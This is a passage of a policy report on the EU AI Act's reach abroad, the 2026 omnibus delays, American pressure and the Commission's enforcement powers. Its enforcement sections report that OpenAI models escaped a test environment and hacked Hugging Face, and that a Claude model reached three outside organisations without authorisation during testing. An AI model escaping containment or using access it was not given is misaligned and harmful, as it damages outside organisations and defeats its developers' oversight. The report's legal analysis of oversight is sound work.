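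Brazil's main AI bill, introduced in 2023, comes closer to the Act. It sorts systems into excessive, high and lower risk, and would require providers to evaluate their systems and report serious incidents. The Senate approved it in late 2024, but the lower house had not passed it by the end of July 2026. Other Brazilian bodies, including the judicial council and the electoral court, have issued binding AI rules. One of these rules requires courts to report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours. It is stricter than much of what other countries have, but it applies to judges and court staff, not to AI companies such as OpenAI.

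Copying the EU's AI Act can also count against a bill, as in Chile. An expert there said that the government's revised text was closely modelled on the Act and that universities, companies and civil society groups had opposed it at public hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. Kenya and Nigeria have also drafted demanding bills, but neither has passed.

Norway is adopting the AI Act itself, according to CEPA. This gives the Act legal effect outside the EU, but it is little evidence that other governments find the Act persuasive, because Norway belongs to the European Economic Area and routinely adopts the EU's single-market laws. Switzerland has no such obligation. An expert who reviewed the Swiss findings for Schwab and colleagues attributed the country's lack of domestic rules to the Act's reach beyond the EU's borders. If so, European law can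 make a neighbour less likely to legislate, because the neighbour expects to benefit anyway.

The Act can also affect companies in countries that have not adopted similar rules. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) describes how European customers pass its requirements to suppliers in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt through questionnaires, audit clauses and contracts. A firm in Lagos that calculates credit scores for a European lender may have to document its testing even if Nigerian law does not require it. These demands mostly concern high-risk products, for which the EU has postponed the Act's requirements, and they do not make model developers test their models for Nigerians.

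### Proposals for an international agreement

A treaty could establish common rules where copying has not, but its negotiators would find little national law to build on. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, 90 ban a use of AI and only 24 ban a capability. None sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect. Loss of control alone appears in four incompatible forms. Emirati ethics principles say that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people, an Australian state asks its agencies about kill switches, India wants human approval for critical actions, and the EU code tells a company not to proceed until it has made the risk acceptable.

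Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for a global pact after the American midterms, hoping that a weaker President Trump would make agreement easier. Virkkunen said the EU was working through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. She argued that incidents such as the hacking of Hugging Face cross borders and are likely to recur. This supports sharing information about incidents, which the Commission already collects under the AI Act, more than it supports persuading other governments to adopt the code.

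Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. The civil society groups that wrote to the European Council in November asked EU leaders to support it. In the same letter, they separately asked the EU to enforce the code fully at home, but they did not propose that the board adopt the code or supervise companies under it.

Britain's proposal is the most recent. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office announced that the UK would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The EU code covers the first three subjects in some form, but the G7's code of conduct and several national guidelines do too, so the overlap does not show that British officials started from the European text.

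Iradukunda's proposal is the most modest and the one that relies most directly on the code. A government would keep its own database of serious incidents, sort them by the code's categories of harm and share the database with the AI Office, which can demand answers from developers and restrict their models in Europe. Kenya could do this without a treaty or a new law on model developers, although its government has yet to set up the reporting channel that its national strategy promises. Iradukunda acknowledged that the better-resourced partner would tend to choose the agenda and the methods, which is a drawback.

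## What delay, simplification and American pressure have changed

The EU has so far postponed the duties for high-risk AI but kept those for providers of general-purpose models on schedule, even though European companies asked for a pause and the American government objected to the code. Sceptics expect such pressure to make the EU postpone or soften its AI rules.

The table gives the starting dates before and after the AI omnibus, the amending law of July 2026.

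| Rule | Before the omnibus | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of model providers | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | No change |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
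| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market, no change for new ones |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

### A late code and a call for a pause

The code was due on 2 May 2025 but came out only on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties for general-purpose AI models began. Because of the delay, opponents could reasonably complain that companies would soon have to meet duties that nobody had yet explained in detail.

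On 3 July the EU AI Champions Initiative, a business campaign, published an open letter asking the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop". According to an AFP report on SpaceDaily, 46 executives backed it, from companies including Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz. The list on the campaign's website now has 58 names. The executives complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" and wanted the pause to cover general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. They argued that it would give companies time to prepare and lawmakers time to simplify the rules.

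The signatories were European, but an American venture capital firm, General Catalyst, leads the campaign. Most of the signatories make products or use other companies' models, so the duties for model providers would hardly have affected them. Mistral, an exception, signed the code about a month after asking for the pause, so it evidently preferred to have the rules later but was willing to accept them.

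The Commission rejected a pause the next day. "There is no stop the clock," its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists at the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). He said that the August 2025 deadline for the model duties and the August 2026 deadline for the high-risk duties were both legal deadlines. Businesses had pressed for a pause, and several EU countries had also suggested one, according to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025).

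Regnier sounded firmer than the Commission was. MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025) noted that the Commission had said in June it was open to a pause if compliance tools were late. At the same briefing, Regnier said the date when signatories would start following the code was open to discussion. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* (2025) reported that the Commission was considering the end of the year. The model duties began on 2 August 2025, but the high-risk duties did not begin on their scheduled date.

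### How the omnibus became law

The Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk duties in November 2025, four months after Regnier had ruled out a pause. The adopted text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explains that the technical standards that show companies how to comply and the national authorities that would supervise them were both behind schedule. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their contact point for supervision was, although the deadline had been August 2025. Without the delay, a firm selling software that sorts job applications might have had to prove that it was accurate before there was an agreed test or a regulator to consult.

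Semafor's *EU mulls AI Act pullback to catch up in AI race* (2025), summarising a Financial Times report, said the Commission was considering the change after months of lobbying by large American technology companies, the Trump administration and European technology groups. It also cited a trade group's survey in which nearly 60 per cent of small European technology businesses said regulation had delayed them.

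Europeans had their own reasons for wanting lighter rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a growing worry that strict regulation would drive investment away from a continent with a small AI industry. The AI omnibus also belonged to a much larger programme. EEAS's *Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline rules* (2026) counts ten packages since February 2025 that simplify EU law on subjects from farming to chemicals, and American pressure over AI can't explain most of them.

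Lawmakers changed the Commission's proposal. In March 2026 the Council, representing member states' governments, added the ban on sexual images and fixed the new dates for high-risk systems, according to a statement republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reported that the compromise in May restored a registration duty for some systems, which the proposal would have dropped. The compromise also shortened the extra time companies would get to mark AI-generated content.

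Parliament voted for the omnibus on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. That was six days before the original deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems.

The omnibus also weakened some duties permanently. Companies that use AI previously had to try to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now they only have to support that understanding. Medium-sized firms get simpler paperwork, and AI in machinery moves mostly from the AI Act to the EU's law on machines.

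The new ban makes the law stricter. A company may not sell an AI system intended to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also may not sell a system built for another purpose, such as an ordinary image generator, if the system foreseeably and repeatably produces such images and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. The same conditions apply to child sexual abuse material.

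### What the omnibus did to model providers and the AI Office

The omnibus did not amend Articles 51 to 55, so the duties of model providers are unchanged. It also did not amend the articles on how the Commission supervises and fines those providers. The Commission gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines on 2 August 2026, as the original Act had scheduled.

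The most direct change is that the omnibus removed the Commission's power under Article 56 to approve a code by a formal legal act and give it general validity across the EU. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its assessment, and providers can still rely on a code that passes. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that formal approval was unnecessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and carry no presumption of conformity. The practical loss is small, but the change removed one way the code might have become more than voluntary.

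Model providers may now also process sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct certain kinds of bias.

The AI Office gained much more power over AI systems, the products built on models. It is now the sole supervisor of most systems whose maker, or another company in the same corporate group, developed the underlying model. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office would normally supervise OpenAI's ChatGPT, while the German authorities would still supervise a chatbot that a Munich firm builds on an OpenAI model. National authorities also still supervise AI in several sensitive areas, including regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing and the courts.

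For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. It can accept a company's promises and make them binding. If a company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can charge it up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €1.4 million a day for a company with €10 billion in annual turnover.

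A company's legal duties for its model are separate from those for the chatbot built on it, but the same engineers often work on both. The omnibus allows officials to use information from these inspections only to enforce the AI Act. The model rules are part of the Act, so officials who found evidence of weak model testing while inspecting a chatbot could presumably use it to enforce those rules.

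Developers also risk larger fines. The new ban applies to their own chatbots and image generators, and the maximum fine for a banned practice is more than twice the maximum for breaching the duties on general-purpose models.

Lawmakers also added a requirement to the Act that the AI Office have adequate resources. They specified that this does not prejudge the EU's budget, so it guarantees no money or staff.

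### The American case

American officials began criticising Europe's AI rules before the code was final. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance attacked the EU's regulation as "excessive". In April the American mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter urging it not to adopt the code as drafted. *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) reported that several European governments also received the letter. This mattered because member states' representatives would later judge whether the code was adequate. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*, the mission called the draft "excessively burdensome". It also objected that parts of the draft had no basis in the Act.

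The administration argues more broadly that Europe regulates an industry it did not build. In its view, American companies took the risks and developed the products, and European officials now raise their costs, slow their launches and fine them. Its complaint that the Commission forced American companies to sign the code fits this view. House Republicans also say that European digital laws censor Americans' speech, though this complaint is mostly about the EU's rules for online platforms.

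Trade gives the administration its strongest leverage. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology platforms. *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?* (Echikson and Bologa, 2026) reports that President Trump called the penalties "highly discriminatory" and threatened tariffs unless the EU reversed them. He also spoke of opening a Section 301 investigation, the usual legal route to tariffs against foreign practices that the United States considers unfair.

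The charge that the AI Act discriminates against American companies is partly right, because they train most of the largest models and so bear most of the heaviest duties. But the Act applies the same duties to Mistral as to OpenAI, and its compute threshold applies regardless of nationality. The omnibus made the imbalance worse by giving more time to European manufacturers but not to model developers. If the Commission raised the threshold to spare European firms, as France and Germany wanted in 2025, the American complaint would be much stronger.

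### What the Commission gave up

In February 2025, the Commission withdrew a proposed law that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. This was possibly the clearest concession to American pressure, and the timing looked suspicious because Vance's attack came in the same month. But Gülen (2025), in *Europe dials back AI rules and officials deny U.S. influence*, reported that Virkkunen said the aim was to cut bureaucracy and make Europe more competitive, and that officials denied Washington had influenced the decision.

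American pressure may also have helped to weaken the code. In March 2025 lawmakers who had helped to write the Act told Fortune (2025) that they feared the code was being weakened, and blamed both American companies and the administration. In April a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory blamed lobbying by large technology companies (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The drafters cut the commitments on systemic risk from sixteen to ten after the third draft, which came out before the American letter, so the letter could have contributed. But companies wanted a lighter text anyway, and nobody has published evidence that separates their influence from their government's.

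The Commission refused the larger demands, adopted the code and started enforcement on time. It also fined Google ten days before its powers over AI models began, when it had an obvious reason to avoid a quarrel. American developers did not follow their government's lead either. An AI Office official said that the companies' attitude to the code had not changed under the new administration (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*), and most of the leading ones later signed it.

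The Commission is considering further measures. In September 2026 Virkkunen told Axios (2026) that the EU was working on a framework for testing models before deployment and giving trusted partners access to them.

American pressure may also come through alliances. In November 2026 the United States tried to turn Pax Silica, its alliance on AI supply chains, into a wider pact on economic security. EU countries worried that the wider pact would limit their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). A government that values its access to American chips may find a clause in such a pact harder to reject than a public threat.

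### What the midterms changed in Brussels

The Democrats' victory in November 2026 gave European officials more people in Washington to talk to. Echikson and Bologa consider AI safety one of the most likely areas of agreement, because Democratic leaders are working on their own rules. Jim Jordan, whose House committee held hearings against European digital law, will lose the chair, and Democrats on the committee have rejected its claims of censorship. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global AI governance, though Uuk notes that she also warned it would take time.

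After the midterm elections, Trump still has the powers that worry the Commission most. He can veto laws and has wide authority over trade and foreign policy. Some Europeans expect him to use that authority more. In Xinhua's *Europe welcomes Democrats' midterm win, but sees little relief ahead* (2026), Wolfgang Ischinger, chairman of the Munich Security Conference, warned of "more acrimony and even more Trump demands on Europe".

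The reported change in Brussels is therefore mainly diplomatic. Officials have renewed their push for an international agreement, but there are no reports that the election made them more willing to fine an American developer. A tariff threat over such a fine would be as credible in December as in July.

### Two readings of the simplification

A sceptical developer could conclude that every EU duty is negotiable. The Commission called August 2026 a legal deadline and then proposed to move it. The withdrawn liability law and the weaker duty on staff training support the same conclusion. The developer might also reason that if enough European manufacturers can win a delay, enough American pressure could too.

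But this reading does not explain why the model duties were not delayed. The executives had specifically requested a pause on them in their letter, and industry lobbyists asked again during the negotiations on the omnibus. Lawmakers could have added the duties to the delay with a single line. They left those duties unchanged, added a ban and gave the AI Office new powers. Lawmakers trying mainly to placate Washington would have been unlikely to do all three.

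The companies that signed the letter mostly faced costs from the high-risk rules, so postponing those rules removed much of their reason to attack the rest of the Act. A defender of the Act could therefore say that the EU protected the model rules by giving way elsewhere. This explanation fits the outcome well, but there is no public evidence that anyone intended such a bargain, and the stated reasons for the omnibus do not include one.

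The most convincing explanation is that the high-risk duties depended on standards that did not exist, while the model duties had a code, which arrived only in July 2025. If the drafters had needed another month, the Commission would have faced the same argument about missing guidance in August, and it had already said that it might accept that argument. The model rules may have survived as much because the code arrived in time as because the Commission was determined to keep them.

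The EU has so far kept both of its main deadlines for model developers, which is a better reason to take the next one seriously than anything a spokesperson says. The high-risk rules will provide a clearer test in December 2027. If the standards are ready by then and lawmakers still postpone the duties, the sceptics will have a much stronger case. Their case would be stronger still if a proposal to suspend fines for model providers followed soon after an American tariff threat.

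## Whether the Commission can enforce the rules

By early December 2026, the only enforcement power the Commission was publicly known to have used against a model provider was its mildest, the request for information. The law allows much stronger measures, up to taking a model off the European market. It is less clear whether the AI Office has enough staff to use these powers, or whether the Act covers the tests in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside organisations.

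### From a question to a recall

The Commission will usually begin by asking for documents. Article 91, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, lets it demand the documentation that providers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of each request, and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Before sending a request, the AI Office may hold what the Act calls a "structured dialogue" with the provider. A provider can let its lawyers reply, but it remains responsible for anything they leave out.

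*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) points out that the Commission can fine a company for refusing to answer its questions. The maximum fine is the same as for failing to assess a dangerous model, so refusing to answer is a poor way to avoid a penalty.

If a provider's answers are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can test the model under Article 92, after consulting the member states' representatives on the AI Board. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its scientific advisers. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office can ask for the source code and appoint independent experts to do the testing.

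*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedural rules. Officials can ask for the model's weights, access to the machines that run it, and as much access as the company's own employees have. They can also require the company to switch off any logging of the officials' activity. This is a sensible precaution, because a developer that could read the Commission's test questions could train its next model to answer them.

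Article 93 concerns what the provider must then change. The Commission can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and appointing a representative in the EU. It can also ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Finally, it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page does not require such an evaluation finding for a recall, which is odd because a recall is much harsher. In practice, the Commission would struggle to show that a recall was "necessary and appropriate" without an evaluation or equally strong evidence.

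These are formally requests, but a company that ignores one risks a fine. During talks with the AI Office, a provider can also offer to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission may then make the offer binding and close the matter. A provider that wants to keep selling its model will probably prefer this to a long dispute.

If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These measures can keep a model off the market. To order them, the Commission needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning evidence that looks sufficient at first sight.

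The procedural rules took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

### How large a fine could be

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million, since 3 per cent of €500 million is €15 million. The turnovers in this table are round numbers chosen to illustrate the rule.

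| Worldwide turnover | 3 per cent of it | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15 per cent |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3 per cent |
| €30 billion | €900 million | €900 million | 3 per cent |
| €300 billion | €9 billion | €9 billion | 3 per cent |

The fixed amount could hurt a small company badly, although the Commission has to keep its fines proportionate. For a fast-growing developer, the percentage cap is lower than it looks because it is based on the previous year's turnover. If a company's turnover doubles in a year, 3 per cent of the previous year's turnover is only 1.5 per cent of the current year's.

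The Commission must also show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. A model's escape from a test does not by itself prove negligence. Officials would have to identify a precaution that a careful developer would have taken and the company did not, and the most obvious way to do that is to compare the company with other developers.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The company can then see the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. It can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

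### The people who would do the work

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement was about to begin. The Office has other staff, but evaluations need specialists, because showing that a developer's tests were too weak takes skills similar to those of the developer's own testers.

Suppose one thorough evaluation takes six people three months. The whole unit could then complete 24 a year if it did nothing else. Even then, it could not closely examine all the tens of models that observers expected to pass the threshold for systemic risk. It would have to choose a few and rely on the companies' own reports for the rest.

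In June 2026 the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to help it enforce the AI Act, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve for two years and concentrate on general-purpose AI. The panel can alert the Commission to a systemic risk and ask it to demand information from a company. Most members work in academia, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel* page, so they can't replace full-time staff. The Commission has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, who works on the verification and control of AI systems.

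For evaluations, the Commission can appoint panel members directly, choose experts from a standing list or hire contractors through public procurement. It must consider whether an expert has worked under contract for any model provider in the past twelve months. This rule makes it harder for a company to influence its own examiner, but it may also exclude some of the best evaluators, because developers are probably the main customers for this kind of testing.

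Tips cost the AI Office much less than evaluations. Mätzler reports that the office has launched separate tools for complaints and whistleblowers. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a channel through which companies that build products on a model can complain that its provider has broken Articles 53 to 55. A small firm may hesitate to report a supplier its product depends on, but an engineer inside a laboratory may know about a skipped test that no official would discover from a model report.

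With these resources the Commission could probably bring one or two strong cases, but it could not routinely check every developer's claims about its training compute and test results. November's open letter to the European Council called for the EU to build the capacity for such checks.

### The summer incidents and the questions that followed

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had broken out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

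| Date in 2026 | What happened | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose the incidents | The Commission cannot yet enforce the rules |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests to model providers | Requests for information |
| October | News emerges of requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents | Requests for information |
| November | The Commission asks both companies for more details | Follow-up questions |
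| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal investigations are in preparation | No formal proceedings |

The August requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler found them less simple than that. They went to providers of general-purpose models in general and covered other subjects besides the incidents.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office some documents voluntarily, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) covered the news on 9 October. That day, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on models that had escaped control. Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. She said one question was whether companies ran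 their models in environments the models could not escape. Five days later in Dublin, she said the requests also covered outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

The Commission's follow-up questions in November were more specific. According to Uuk's summary of a report in the news outlet Rapporteur, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

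According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. No proceedings had opened by 6 December, when Stanciuc's article appeared.

News reports sometimes blur the distinction between asking questions and opening proceedings. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as "investigating" the two companies in October, which is fair in everyday English. Under the procedural rules, however, the Commission opens proceedings by a separate decision, with a view to a possible fine. It can ask questions, evaluate a model or request changes without that decision. Opening proceedings would show that the Commission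 was seriously considering a fine, but it would not be a finding that either company had broken the law. The Commission could also close the case without a penalty, and reopen it if the company turned out to have supplied misleading information.

The Commission has moved from general questions to specific ones in about three months, which is some evidence against the sceptics' view that it would avoid any conflict with leading American developers. So far, though, it has only asked the companies to answer questions, and a fine could provoke American threats like those that followed the penalty against Google in July.

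### Whether the Act covers testing before release

The main legal obstacle is Article 2 of the Act, which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Both incidents happened during tests. Constantin reports that lawyers have argued that this exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority.

Companies that rely on the research exemption have some support from legal scholarship and the Commission's statements. Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, conclude that the exemption seems to protect companies' internal research and development. On their reading, lawmakers wanted to let companies experiment fairly freely as long as the product complied with the law when it went on sale. In a dispute with the Commission, a company's lawyers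 would cite its statement, quoted in the paper, that the Act is "not applicable to any activities related to AI research, testing, and development" before a product reaches the market.

The exemption exists because a prototype that never leaves the laboratory usually cannot hurt anyone outside it, so a regulator can wait for the finished product. That assumption fails for an agent that can attack other companies from inside the laboratory. But the wording of the law remains the same, and a court may decide that only lawmakers can close the gap.

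The Commission's better argument is that the incidents are evidence of whether developers met duties that clearly do apply. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If a car's brakes fail on a private test track, the manufacturer has not broken the rules of the road, but if it then sells the same car without finding out why they failed, the test is good evidence that it did not take safety seriously. Similarly, a developer whose model attacks outsiders during a test has to take that into account when it assesses the model's risks.

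The Act also clearly creates some duties before release. For example, a provider must notify the Commission that a model will pass the compute threshold, and this duty may arise before training is finished. The Commission recognises in its questions and answers that certain duties relate to the development stage, according to Lexis+, a legal information service. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code, which commits them to assess and reduce risks during development. It would be awkward for either company to argue that the law does not apply to development after making written promises to the AI Office about that stage.

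How strong the Commission's case is depends largely on what happened to the model afterwards:

- If the model was already on sale in the EU when the test took place, the exemption for testing before release would be a poor fit, and the provider's full duties would apply.
- If the developer released the model in the EU after the test, the Commission could ask whether the risk assessment and the model report dealt properly with the incident.
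- If the developer never released the model, the Commission would have to connect the incident to a different model, or to weaknesses in the company's safety framework as a whole.

In July, Stan described one of the two OpenAI models as Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was on the European market by then, OpenAI would have difficulty relying on the exemption for it. The other model's position could be quite different, even though both took part in the same attack.

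Another possible argument for the Commission looks weaker. The exemption for work before release does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that hacking a real company counts as such testing. But *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes real-world testing as temporary testing outside the laboratory, with human participants and approval from the authorities. The companies did not plan to test their models on Hugging Face or anyone else, so an accident of this sort would not fit that description well.

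The companies could also argue that a fine for what they did in July would be retroactive, because they disclosed the incidents before the Commission had the power to fine them. The Commission could avoid most of this argument by focusing on what they did, or failed to do, after 2 August. For example, it could fine a company for answering an October request incompletely, without settling how far the research exemption extends.

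Article 55 concerns systemic risks at Union level, which may be why the Commission has asked whether the incidents affected organisations in the EU. The open letter to the European Council says AI systems attacked European computer systems. If the replies confirm this, the companies will find it harder to present the incidents as an American matter.

### Models that developers use in-house

A developer can also use a finished model inside the company for months before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Researchers call this internal deployment. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for about six months before its public release, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). Pistillo, a researcher at Apollo Research, is particularly concerned about companies that use their best models to build even more capable ones. The legal arguments differ from those about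 testing because the company is using the model for work rather than finding out what it does.

The wording of Article 2 favours the developers at first sight. It applies the Act to companies that place general-purpose models on the market. For AI systems, the products built on models, it also covers putting them "into service", which the Act defines to include a company's own use in the Union. Article 2 does not use that phrase for models, so a developer could argue that a model used only by its own staff has never been placed on the market.

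Pistillo addresses this with Recital 97 in the Act's preamble, which says a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. A bare model can't do much work. To write and run code, it needs access to files, software tools and computing power, and once it has these it is part of a system. On this reading, almost any useful in-house agent would bring its model under the Act.

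The same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", which suggests that lawmakers did not want the exemption to cover them. A developer would answer that a recital may help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, and Pistillo also accepts this limit.

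A separate exemption covers models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo interprets it narrowly, by analogy with the EU's law on chemicals. That law defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance per year, and has separate rules for research aimed at developing a product. A small model that researchers deliberately trained to deceive them, to study deception, would count as scientific research, but a model that makes the company's next commercial model cheaper to train would not. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, as Pistillo admits, because some clearly non-commercial research takes place on an enormous scale.

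Even on this broad reading, geography could limit the Act's reach. An American developer that uses an agent only in California is not using it "in the Union". Pistillo suggests that the rules on AI systems might still apply if staff in Europe used the agent or its results, for example if engineers in Dublin worked with code it had written in San Francisco. But those rules concern the system, so the Commission would still need Recital 97 to apply the duties for the model.

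Pistillo calls it an open question whether the rules cover models that developers use only internally. The Commission's 2025 guidelines take a middle position by covering internal use that is essential to providing a service to others. They would cover a developer that runs its customer support on an unreleased model, but a developer that uses the model only to design its successor could argue that they don't apply.

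California's SB 53 is clearer because it expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. If the Court of Justice interpreted the AI Act narrowly, SB 53 would apply to a developer's in-house models, but the AI Act largely would not. The EU could then hardly set the standard for that part of AI safety, even though it can impose much larger fines than California.

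### How hard to press the first case

The signatories of the open letter want the Commission to follow its requests with what they call the full escalation ladder, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk, they argue that systemic risk changed dramatically in 2026 because the latest models acquired dangerous hacking abilities and some systems escaped control. If the Commission only asked questions after attacks on four outside organisations, other developers could reasonably conclude that it would rarely go further.

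Moving too quickly is also risky. A company that lost a case over the research exemption would probably appeal, and if the Commission were then defeated, every developer would learn which activities the Act does not cover. The Commission could reduce that risk by first evaluating a model already on sale in the EU, because that is where the Commission's legal position is strongest. It would need an evaluation anyway before it could ask for measures against a systemic risk.

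Binding commitments might achieve more than a fine. If OpenAI promised to cut its test environments off from the internet and let outside experts check them, the Commission could make that promise binding. OpenAI would have little reason to test the same model less securely for customers outside Europe, so the commitment would also protect companies in Canada or India from another escape.

However, OpenAI and Anthropic both have strong reasons to secure their tests without European pressure, because no developer wants its models to attack potential customers. The replies to the November questions should record what the two companies had changed before the Commission opened any proceedings, which would help show whether a commitment went further than those changes.
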